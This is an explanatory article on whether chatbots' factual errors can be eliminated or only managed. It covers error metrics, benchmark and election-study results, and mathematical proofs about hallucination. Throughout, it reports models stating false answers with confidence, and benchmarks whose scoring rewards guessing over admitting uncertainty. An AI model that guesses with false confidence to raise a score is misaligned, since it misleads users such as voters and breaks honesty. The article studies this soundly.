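# Managing versus eliminating factual errors in chatbot output

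## What a factual error is and how often chatbots make them

Chatbots that run on large language models sometimes state false things about the world, usually in the same fluent and assured tone as true ones. For example, the chatbot Muse Spark twice gave November 4 as the date of the 2026 US midterm elections in a study of election answers published that September by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that works on disinformation (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Americans voted on November 3, so anyone who relied on the answer would have turned up a day late.

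Specialists disagree about whether chatbots' factual errors can be eliminated or only managed. Some think no model will ever be free of them, and that they have to be managed by checking the output, informing users better and setting rules about who is responsible for the harm. Others think a model can avoid them by declining to answer when it is unsure. The question is hard to settle partly because people count different things as errors. In tests of deployed chatbots in 2025 and 2026, the share of faulty answers ranged from about 5% to 90%.

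### How a chatbot comes to state something false

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting it until it predicts the next piece well. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues any text in a likely way. A base model may respond to a question with a list of further questions, so the developer fine-tunes it, training it further on chosen examples or with rewards so that it behaves as a helpful assistant. Neither stage creates a database of facts that someone could inspect and correct. The model's knowledge is spread over billions of numerical settings, and the same process produces both well-attested facts and plausible inventions.

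A deployer is the organisation that offers a service built on the model. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, while an airline that buys access to another company's model for its support chatbot is only a deployer. Deployers can add their own instructions and filters, as well as retrieval, in which the system fetches documents such as web pages for the model to use while answering. The user is the person who asks the chatbot a question and acts on its answer.

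Researchers call a plausible factual error stated with confidence a hallucination, and the usual cause is guessing. If a user asks for the birthday of a little-known chemist and the training text mentioned it once or never, the model has little basis for an answer but can still produce a date that looks right. A chatbot may also say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, because many people have written this and the model learned the false claim from them. Other statements, such as last year's benefit rates, were true when the developer collected the training text but are now out of date.

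The cause of an error matters because different causes need different remedies. A model that is guessing could in principle detect that it has little basis for an answer and abstain (decline to answer), for example by saying "I don't know". The same check would not catch a falsehood copied from the training text, because that text may support it as firmly as it supports many true things.

An answer can also contradict material that the user supplied. If a contract sets a notice period of 30 days and the chatbot's summary gives 60, a reader can find the error by checking the contract alone. But an answer that matches its source can still be false. For example, a chatbot that accurately repeats an out-of-date page from a county election office can give a voter the wrong deadline.

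### Measuring errors when a model may abstain

When asked a factual question with one right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share that it answers wrongly. The two need not add up to 100%, because the model may abstain on some questions. Many tests report only accuracy, which gives full credit for a lucky guess and none for an abstention.

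The hallucination rate divides the number of wrong answers by a smaller total, the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. It therefore measures how often the model makes a false statement instead of abstaining when it lacks the answer.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If about 80% of the statements a model makes with 80% confidence are true, it is well calibrated at that level. If only half are true, it is overconfident. Confidence may be stated as a percentage, or implied by the wording or by the fact that the model answered at all. A model with little knowledge can be well calibrated if its confidence is correspondingly low.

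*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, or standard test, built around these distinctions for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The benchmark's original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources and discards those that are ambiguous or too easy, aiming for questions only an expert could answer. The models answer from memory, without retrieval. They are told to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than answering incorrectly.

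A second model then grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, and an answer of 28.0 is wrong. An answer of 25 is "partially correct", a fourth class for answers that are accurate but not precise enough, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as an abstention. The benchmark's index is

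100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions,

or more simply the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, and abstentions and partial answers add nothing either way.

The first published results, from November 2025, show how much an accuracy score can leave out. Some of the figures below are calculated from those that Jackson and colleagues report.

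| Model (November 2025) | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5's share of false answers was ten percentage points higher. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered far fewer questions correctly than either, but it was also wrong less often because it usually declined to answer.

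Models have improved greatly since then, but the scores don't show by how much. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new version than on the old one. On the current page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first at its highest setting, with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. The difference between the two is the error rate, 12%. Fable failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, and its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, is about 57% (rounding in the published figures could move this by some six points).

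The 57% hallucination rate leaves out the questions Fable got right. It is the share of the remaining questions, the hardest fifth of an already hard test, on which Fable gave a false answer despite the instruction to abstain. The share of all its answers that were false is much lower. Among the questions it got plainly right or plainly wrong, about 13% were wrong.

The lowest hallucination rate on the same page is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting. Whatever its accuracy, its error rate must therefore be below about 4%, at most a third of Fable's. This caution comes with fewer correct answers, and the published figures allow a minimum estimate of the difference. Versions of Fable have the three highest index values, the lowest of which is 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate that got 67% of the questions right would score about 66 and rank among them. Gemini 4 Carbon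 does not, so it must answer at least 12 fewer questions in every 100 correctly than Fable does.

Which of the two is preferable depends on how bad a wrong answer is relative to a missing one. The index weights the two equally. If it deducted three points for each wrong answer instead of one, Fable's score would fall from 67 to 43, while a model that is almost never wrong would lose very little. A low hallucination rate also does not measure knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third on that measure, at 8%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their index, which is that a model that abstained from every question would score zero, enough to have placed fourth of the 36 models in their first round. Even the model that abstained most often attempted 42% of the questions.

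### What tests of deployed chatbots count as an error

Most people use a model through a service with web search, and many ask about things that changed recently. Researchers who test these services have to judge whole paragraphs rather than check short answers against a fixed key, and each team decides for itself what counts as an error.

The 2026 US midterms prompted several such tests. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports on 151,872 answers that the firm Dewey Digital collected for the nonprofit from seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and the two AI features of Google Search. The researchers asked about 63 closely contested races, taking their wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what voters type. In an October sample of questions about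 how to vote, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all types of question, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim.

The averages hide wide differences between services. Innovating for the Public Good found false or outdated statements in a third of Claude's answers about how to vote, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude had the highest rate of the three, while Fable ranked first on AA-Omniscience, but the two tests measure different things. AA-Omniscience tests recall of settled facts and explicitly instructs models to abstain when unsure. An answer about a registration deadline depends on which page the service fetches and whether that page is current. The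 services also abstained more often in Spanish, where 32% of voting answers were a refusal, an error or no answer at all, against 14% for the same questions in English.

ISD found that 29% of answers to its general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, about twice the 13.9% that Innovating for the Public Good found. But 16% were only incomplete or unclear. Another 6% were inaccurate and 6% were outdated, which is also a kind of factual error, so the error rate was about 12%, close to Innovating for the Public Good's figure. ISD judged the consequences more strictly, and considered 12% of answers capable of meaningfully misleading voters, double Innovating for the Public Good's share.

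Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, reported a much more alarming number. For its *Introducing NewsBench*, experts judged 12,542 answers from four chatbots to 3,136 questions about politics, the economy, health and other news topics. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. About three in five of the failed answers therefore contained no factual error and failed on other grounds.

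Even the 36% figure should be interpreted carefully, because it counts answers with "at least one" error, and a long answer makes many statements. If each statement had a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, about a third of answers with 20 statements would contain an error. Errors don't accumulate this way in a benchmark of one-line questions, which is one reason its error rates don't carry over to conversation.

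The newest large study by broadcasters, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), raises the same problem of definition. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC brought together 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Their journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to the German broadcaster DW, which took part, they rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the handling of editorial comment and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and sourcing problems in 31%. The union was still citing these figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), although developers had released several generations of models since the study.

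Sourcing problems explain most of the gap between the four assistants. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, 37% of Copilot's, 36% of ChatGPT's and 30% of Perplexity's. It treats these figures as error rates, but they include answers that gave no source, which may be entirely true. Gemini attributed something wrongly or gave no source in 72% of its answers. The study also found plain factual errors. Perplexity, for instance, described surrogacy as illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law does not regulate it.

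In August 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published an analysis of how chatbots answer a harder kind of question, about claims its reporters were still checking. From February, the reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutrally worded question about each claim shortly before publishing their own article. Over five months they recorded 39 major errors. For example, several models accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken aeroplane window as real. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. The 39 entries also don't equal the number of wrong answers, because one entry can cover several models. In one entry, four models dated a video of a September 2025 march to May 2026. Six entries concern answers given after the fact check was online. In one of these, Grok no longer repeated a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran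 Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but denied that he was the mayor.

The companies objected to the method. Full Fact had tested the models through developer interfaces, which OpenAI said did not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also said the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that, on a retest, its website gave answers that consistently debunked the same claims. These are fair points about how often ordinary users would see such errors. However, Google's retest is weak evidence on breaking news because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when published fact checks were available. The reporters had seen models correct their answers by citing those fact checks.

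Full Fact's later project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, used more everyday questions. Staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate and reliable, but the chatbots repeatedly presented old information as current, and rules from one UK nation as if they applied in all four. A statement about such a rule can be true for a reader in England and false for one in Scotland, which makes it hard to mark as simply right or wrong.

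Web search can supply a missing fact, but it also changes how a chatbot fails. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asks ten leading chatbots about false claims in circulation. In August 2025 they repeated the falsehood 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The Decoder reports that refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year, as the services added live search. If the remaining answers all rebutted the claim, accuracy rose from 51% to 65%, but the hallucination rate as defined above rose from 37% to 100%, because every response that wasn't correct was now false. Many of these errors came from websites that spread falsehoods deliberately, rather than from guessing. A model is unlikely to register doubt when several pages state the same claim as fact, so instructing it to abstain when unsure may not prevent these errors.

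## The case that errors cannot be eliminated

Several mathematical proofs support the view that chatbots' factual errors can only be managed. The best known, from the theory of computation, applies to every model that runs on a computer but concerns questions that almost nobody asks. Proofs from statistics and information theory cover fewer systems and concern errors more like those users see, such as invented dates.

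### A question that every model gets wrong

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) asked in *Hallucination is Inevitable* whether any training procedure could produce a model that answers every question correctly. They worked with a simplified world, because real questions are often vague or have several good answers. In this world, a function f assigns exactly one correct answer to every question, where a question is any finite string of characters. A model is a computable function from questions to answers, which means that a program can work out each answer in a finite time. During training, the model receives as many pairs of questions and correct answers as the developer likes, and it changes after each pair.

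The paper defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, its answer to at least one question differs from the correct one. This definition is wider than the usual one because it counts every mismatch, including a slip in arithmetic.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose someone writes out a numbered list of models, with every stage of every model's training as a separate entry, and a second numbered list of all questions. The two lists form a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. With whole numbers as answers, its top corner might look like this:

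| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | **3** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Xu and colleagues construct the correct answers by changing each entry on the diagonal, shown in bold. Here, adding one turns 4, 2 and 3 into 5, 3 and 4. Model 0 is then wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on down the list. Model 2 happens to get question 0 right, but it still fails on question 2. More training does not help, because the list already contains the model's later stages.

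A second version of the proof shows that each model fails on infinitely many questions. The correct answer to each question is defined to differ from the answers of every model numbered up to and including that question's number. For question 5, it differs from the answers of models 0 to 5. Model 5 is therefore wrong about question 5 and all later questions.

The argument requires a program that can list the models. Such a program exists for all current language models, because their running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. No program can list all computable functions that always give an answer, so for the general case Xu and colleagues take one model at a time and define the correct answers so that it makes errors. A model therefore cannot remove all its errors by checking its own work, because the model and its checking procedure together form another computable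 function.

The correct answers in this proof depend on what the models answer, and at least one kind of real question has the same property. Imagine a program that takes the text of any program as input, asks a particular chatbot what that program outputs when run on its own text, and prints the chatbot's reply with one letter added. If someone asks the chatbot what this new program outputs when run on its own text, the program prints something different from whatever the chatbot replies. The question has a definite answer, which anyone with a copy of the model can find by running the program. Every chatbot that gives a fixed reply to each question therefore fails to answer at least one real question correctly, though it can avoid stating anything false by replying that it doesn't know.

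Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also exempt models that get information about the truth from a source other than training pairs, such as a database or a search engine. They acknowledge a more important limit, which is that the proof does not account for errors on problems within a model's computing power. Recalling when a county votes or when a chemist was born takes no difficult computation. The tasks they list as certain to produce errors take far more, such as printing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. At n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ such strings, too many for any computer to print.

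### Checking, confidence and change

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) extended the argument from answering questions to checking answers. According to Karpowicz's summary in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), they reduced the detection of a model's own hallucinations to the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs, so a perfect, universal error checker is impossible. A checker could still settle many cases and mark the rest as undecided, just as programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop.

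Karpowicz proves a different kind of impossibility by treating a language model as an auction in which internal components, each with partial knowledge, compete to shape the answer. Ideally, the answer would report the components' knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supplied, draw on every relevant component and be the best their knowledge supports. The proof shows that no way of combining the components can meet all four conditions when they compete over a fact they all hold.

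One of Karpowicz's examples is a question about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has learned that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. It can satisfy the user by inventing a 15% cut in tariffs, or it can truthfully report the negotiations and say that it has no information about the outcome, which may disappoint. The theorem applies only under stated conditions, and it concerns excess confidence rather than falsehood, as Karpowicz points out. An overconfident answer may be true. The size of the excess also depends on how the analyst divides the model into components, so the theorem sets no minimum for the error rate.

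Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that errors are inevitable because the world changes and keeps presenting new cases. A model can in principle correct a false memory, because the right answer is in its training text. It can't correct a wrong generalisation this way when the case is one it has never seen. Abstaining from everything outside the training text would avoid these errors, but it would make the system nearly useless. For example, the system would not work out 1 × 2 even after learning that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x. A detector trained to catch the errors has the same weakness, because it too must judge new cases.

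Bowen Xu does not count outdated knowledge as hallucination, but outdated knowledge still causes factual errors. Xu's argument is philosophical rather than mathematical. It gives good reason to think that no system can guarantee correct answers about cases it has not seen, but it does not establish whether such errors are common or rare.

### How often the unavoidable failures occur

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal proof and strengthen it by constructing a single set of correct answers on which every computable model fails infinitely often. They argue, however, that infinitely many failures can still be rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails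 on infinitely many, but users encounter a failure only about once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues then prove that this can happen whatever the correct answers are and however often users ask each question. Given enough training examples, a suitable training method can make the probability of a failure as small as desired. The examples must all be correct and come from the same distribution as the users' questions.

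The proof uses a simple program that memorises the question-answer pairs it has seen and returns a blank for everything else. With enough data, it will have seen almost every question short enough to be common. But the amount of data needed grows exponentially with question length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁵⁷ possible strings of 40 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also show that, without assumptions about the structure of language, no method can do much better in the worst case. They do not recommend rote memorisation, but use the proof to argue that if a chatbot errs often in practice, the cause must lie in its data or its training method, because the diagonal argument cannot explain frequent errors.

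Tests on real questions support this point, but they also show that the errors are far from negligible. In February 2026, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested four leading models of the time on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The scores imply error rates of 28% for Gemini 3 Pro, 30% for Claude Opus 4.5, 44% for GPT-5 and 47% for Grok 4. These questions are obscure (one asks in which years Santa Anna was vice president), so the rates overstate what an ordinary user would see. In the election study by Innovating for the Public Good, which used everyday questions, about 5% of answers still contained a clear factual error, and none of the questions in either test is hard to compute.

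In the example with halving probabilities, the questions after the twentieth hardly matter because each is half as likely as the one before. The probabilities of real questions fall much more slowly. Almost nobody asks about the birthday of any particular little-known person, but there are millions of such people, and questions about them can add up to a sizeable share of all questions. Statistical proofs concern how large that share is and how a model answers the questions in it.

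### Why producing valid text is harder than recognising it

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the 2026 article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

The 2026 article, by three researchers who worked at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, traces such errors to pretraining. It proves that a model produces errors at least about twice as often as it confuses valid and invalid statements when used as a classifier. Anything that makes true and false statements hard for a model to tell apart therefore also leads to false output.

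The proof divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each set. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model produces a text from E.

The next step is a test of recognition. Half of the test items come from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random, each with equal probability. To turn the model into a classifier, Kalai and colleagues call a text valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. The share of test items that this classifier gets wrong is the misclassification rate. The theorem is

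err ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is a measure of poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to texts above the threshold and the total probability of those same texts in the training distribution.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each forces the model to produce errors:

- **It accepts an error.** Each error has a probability of 1/(2|E|) of being the test item, because errors make up half of the test. If the classifier accepts it, the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The model therefore produces such errors at least twice as often as they appear as mistakes in the test.
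- **It rejects a valid text.** Valid texts make up the other half of the test, so the rejected ones are twice as common in the training distribution as in the test. Apart from the difference δ, the model must give texts below the threshold as much total probability as the training distribution does. The valid texts there can take up only a little of it, at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| in total. The rest goes to errors.

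Adding the two parts gives the theorem. The version for a model that answers questions works the same way, except that it counts the valid and invalid responses to each question. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about half a percentage point.

The theorem gives a useful bound only when δ is small. Pretraining adjusts the model to make the training text as probable as possible. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling that total would improve the fit, so a well-trained base model should have a small δ. Fine-tuning has other objectives and can make δ large. For instance, a model that abstains from every question makes no errors, and its δ is large enough to cancel the bound.

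### The minimum error rate for facts mentioned once

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. For these, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from how often the facts appear in the training text:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- **err** is the error rate, which Kalai and colleagues call the hallucination rate.
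- **sr** is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the training data. Abstentions don't count as answers.
- **min|E|** is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest.
- **N** is the number of training examples, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- **δ** is the calibration term from the previous theorem.

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people or facts. Suppose 100 training examples each give one person's birthday. Twenty people appear once each, and eight people appear ten times each. The singleton rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%, although 20 of the 28 people (about 71%) appear only once.

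The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much is missing from the training data, an idea that goes back to Turing. If a fifth of the observations in a sample are of things that appear only once, roughly a fifth of future observations will be of something new. When a question is about a birthday that isn't in the training data, the model has no basis for an answer. A base model that imitates text in which people usually answer such questions will answer them too, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

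With a singleton rate of 0.20 and 364 wrong dates, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The third term allows for chance variation in the training data and shrinks as the number of examples, N, grows. At one million examples it is about 0.118, so the minimum error rate is about 0.077 − δ. At ten billion examples it is about 0.002, and the minimum is about 0.193 − δ. A model with good calibration would then answer at least 19% of such questions wrongly. The minimum rises because a larger N makes the estimate more precise at a given singleton rate, not because more data itself causes more errors. In practice, more text may also lower the singleton rate by repeating some of the one-off facts.

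The supplement to the same article shows that the bound is nearly exact. It describes a simple learner that memorises every answer in the training data. For all other questions, the learner abstains as often as the training data do and otherwise picks an answer at random. This learner has δ = 0, and with ten billion examples there is at least a 99% probability that its error rate is at most about 0.20.

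The proof assumes that each correct answer is random, is unrelated to the others and can be written in only one way, and that the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where these conditions fail, for example because real training text contains errors. That is plausible, but facts are often less random than the proof assumes. A person's graduation date, for instance, gives a clue to their year of birth.

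The bound does not explain every kind of error. Training text mentions the capitals of countries many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the formula gives no minimum error rate. Models rarely get them wrong. But titles of books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, and models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest the cause may be a poor model, one that represents the facts badly even though they appear in its training text. They illustrate this with an old type of model that predicts each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If sentences about women and men are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

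Miao and Kearns (2026) tested the predicted relationship between hallucinations, the singleton rate and calibration, and Kalai and colleagues report that the results largely support it. The experiments included n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. Researchers can fully control the training data of such small models, but the models are much simpler than a modern chatbot.

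### Models that go beyond their training text

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration isn't enough by itself to eliminate errors, although the bound allows a model to make none if δ is large. They use an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, in which a model produces statements without being given a question. A statement counts as true if it can occur in the source of the training text. The innovation rate is the probability that the model produces a statement absent from the training text.

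Das and Srivastava assume that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that the training text does not indicate which unseen statements are true. Under these assumptions, a model that produces any new statements has a very high probability of producing some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. If it spreads its output over many unseen statements, most of them will be false, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for picking true ones. For example, if at most one in a thousand unseen statements is true, then with a probability of at least 90%, at least 99% of the model's new output is false. More training text does not change this as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

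The second assumption is far too strong for language as a whole. A model can put a familiar fact into new words, and one that has learned arithmetic can state a correct sum that no one has written down. The theorem is more convincing for birthdays, telephone numbers and other details without a pattern.

Das and Srivastava also trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews and compared the share of output that was new with the share that human and AI judges rejected. The two shares were close throughout. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a customer review, so the experiment tested whether the output made sense and provides little evidence about factual errors.

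### Errors from limited memory

Limited memory can cause errors even when no training data is missing. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML) assumes that a model has seen every true fact during training and may treat everything else as false. The paper proves that the model will still accept some false claims with high confidence if it has too little memory for the facts.

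A comparison with a ticket inspector shows why. The inspector's notebook is too small to hold the long random number on every valid ticket, so the inspector computes a short code from each number and writes down the codes. At the gate, the inspector admits anyone whose ticket produces a code in the notebook. All valid tickets pass, and so do a few forged ones whose codes happen to match. Computer scientists use data structures of this kind, such as Bloom filters, to save space. At best, each extra bit of memory per ticket halves the share of forged tickets that pass.

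In Guo and Li's theorem, a model with b bits of memory per fact assigns every claim a confidence between 0 and 1. A logarithmic penalty applies to low confidence in facts and high confidence in false claims. When facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible claims, the best possible model gives all facts the same high confidence. It gives that same confidence to a share 2⁻ᵇ of the false claims and zero to the rest. That share is one in 1,024 with 10 bits per fact and about one in a million with 20 bits.

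In the best model, some false claims have the same confidence as facts, rather than the middling confidence that would let a threshold filter out doubtful claims. Any threshold low enough to keep the facts therefore also keeps these false claims.

A developer could instead train a model to accept fewer facts. Under Guo and Li's general formula for yes-or-no decisions, a model with the same 10 bits per fact that rejected half of the true facts could accept as few as one false claim in about four million. This would be a large improvement for a system whose users can tolerate many refusals. But as the number of plausible claims grows without limit, the rate of accepted false claims reaches zero only if the model has unlimited memory or rejects everything.

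To test the theorem, Guo and Li trained very small neural networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, the networks gave some other strings the same high confidence as learned ones. They used only about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for the difference between their scores for learned and unlearned strings. The networks stored roughly two bits per adjustable parameter. At two bits per fact, the formula implies that even the best model accepts a quarter of all false claims.

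Guo and Li then fine-tuned an existing model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 identification numbers at a time, using either random numbers or the ISBNs of real books. The results were 14% to 22% above the minimum for both. Pretraining made the model learn faster, but it did not noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and errors. A model can also have much less memory available for one kind of fact than its total size suggests, because facts compete for space with grammar, reasoning and everything else it learns.

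These experiments measure how a model judges claims supplied by someone else. A chatbot generates its own claims and may never produce most of the false ones it would accept, so the share of false claims accepted is not an error rate in the usual sense. The theorem also covers only facts that follow no pattern and that the model must store internally. Retrieval avoids the limit because the facts are stored in documents outside the model.

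### Avoiding falsehoods or covering every truth

In work on the theory of language learning, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied a learner that sees only valid sentences from an unknown language and gets no feedback on its mistakes. Earlier work had shown that such a learner cannot in general identify the language. As Das and Srivastava recount, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point after which every new sentence it produces is valid.

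Avoiding errors reduces variety. Suppose the examples so far are the numbers 12, 24 and 36. A cautious learner continues with other multiples of 12, which are valid under many possible rules. If the actual rule is "even numbers", the cautious learner makes no errors but leaves out 2, 10 and most other valid answers. A bolder learner offers all even numbers and makes errors if the rule is "multiples of 12". More data would eventually solve the problem in this small example, but it never does for many richer families of languages. Kalai and colleagues summarise the work of Kleinberg and Mullainathan and of Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) as showing that a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

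This trade-off matters less for a chatbot that answers factual questions than for one meant to write with great variety. Users need correct answers to the questions they ask, and few need a system that can produce every true statement. They may accept an abstention when the system has no correct answer. The learner in these proofs also lacks information about which outputs are wrong, and fine-tuning can supply it.

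### Which systems the results cover

Most chatbots in use are fine-tuned and many use retrieval, so a proof about base models does not automatically apply to them. The results differ in how broadly they apply and what would make them stop applying.

| Result | Systems covered | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | Any computable system that answers every question | Abstention |
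| Minimum error rate from singletons (Kalai and colleagues) | In practice, base models | Fine-tuning that makes the model abstain; retrieval |
| Innovation (Das and Srivastava) | Any model that makes new statements with no clue to their truth | Patterns in the facts; feedback on errors |
| Limited memory (Guo and Li) | Any model that stores patternless facts in too little memory, fine-tuned or not | Retrieval; rejecting every claim |
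| Validity against coverage (Kleinberg and Mullainathan; Kalavasis and colleagues) | Systems that generalise from valid examples alone, for many families of languages | Narrower output; feedback on errors |

Only the singleton result is specific to base models. Its underlying inequality holds for any model, but it sets a useful minimum only while δ is small, and fine-tuning can increase δ. The 19% figure for birthdays therefore does not predict the error rate of a finished chatbot. The diagonal argument applies most widely. Xu and colleagues exempt systems with outside knowledge from their theorem, but a chatbot with a fixed database is still a computable function. Unless it abstains, it will also give a wrong answer to the question about the program that adds a letter to its reply.

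No result in the table rules out a system that avoids all factual errors by declining often enough. A database of stored answers that declines everything else would be such a system. A useful chatbot has to decline more selectively, and the limited-memory theorem is the most serious obstacle to that. If a model is as confident in some falsehoods as in the facts it has learned, it cannot use its confidence to decline the questions it would answer with those falsehoods while still answering the ones it would get right.

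## The case that errors can be avoided by declining to answer

In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots can avoid errors. Their example is a system that answers only questions whose answers are in its database, plus sums such as 3 + 8, which it works out with a calculator. They argue that errors are inevitable only for base models, and that a finished chatbot can abstain when it is uncertain. In a summary on OpenAI's website, they gave this ability to abstain as their reason for rejecting the claim that errors are inevitable.

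"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of errors largely to how developers test models. Benchmark scores influence which version of a model a developer releases, and most benchmarks give a higher score to a model that guesses than to one that admits it doesn't know. The paper proposes changing the scoring.

### Why guessing raises a test score

Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p for answering and zero for abstaining, so it should answer whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at an unknown birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove more generally in their *Nature* article that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring,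 whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

Ranking models by accuracy can favor one that makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and the newer GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained from 63.2%. Their hallucination rates, which are wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined, were about 97% and 25%.

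Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. It now answered questions it had previously declined, which made up about 62% of all the questions, and got roughly nine in ten of them wrong. GPT-5-mini had therefore been right to decline most of these questions, but it received no credit for doing so under the usual score.

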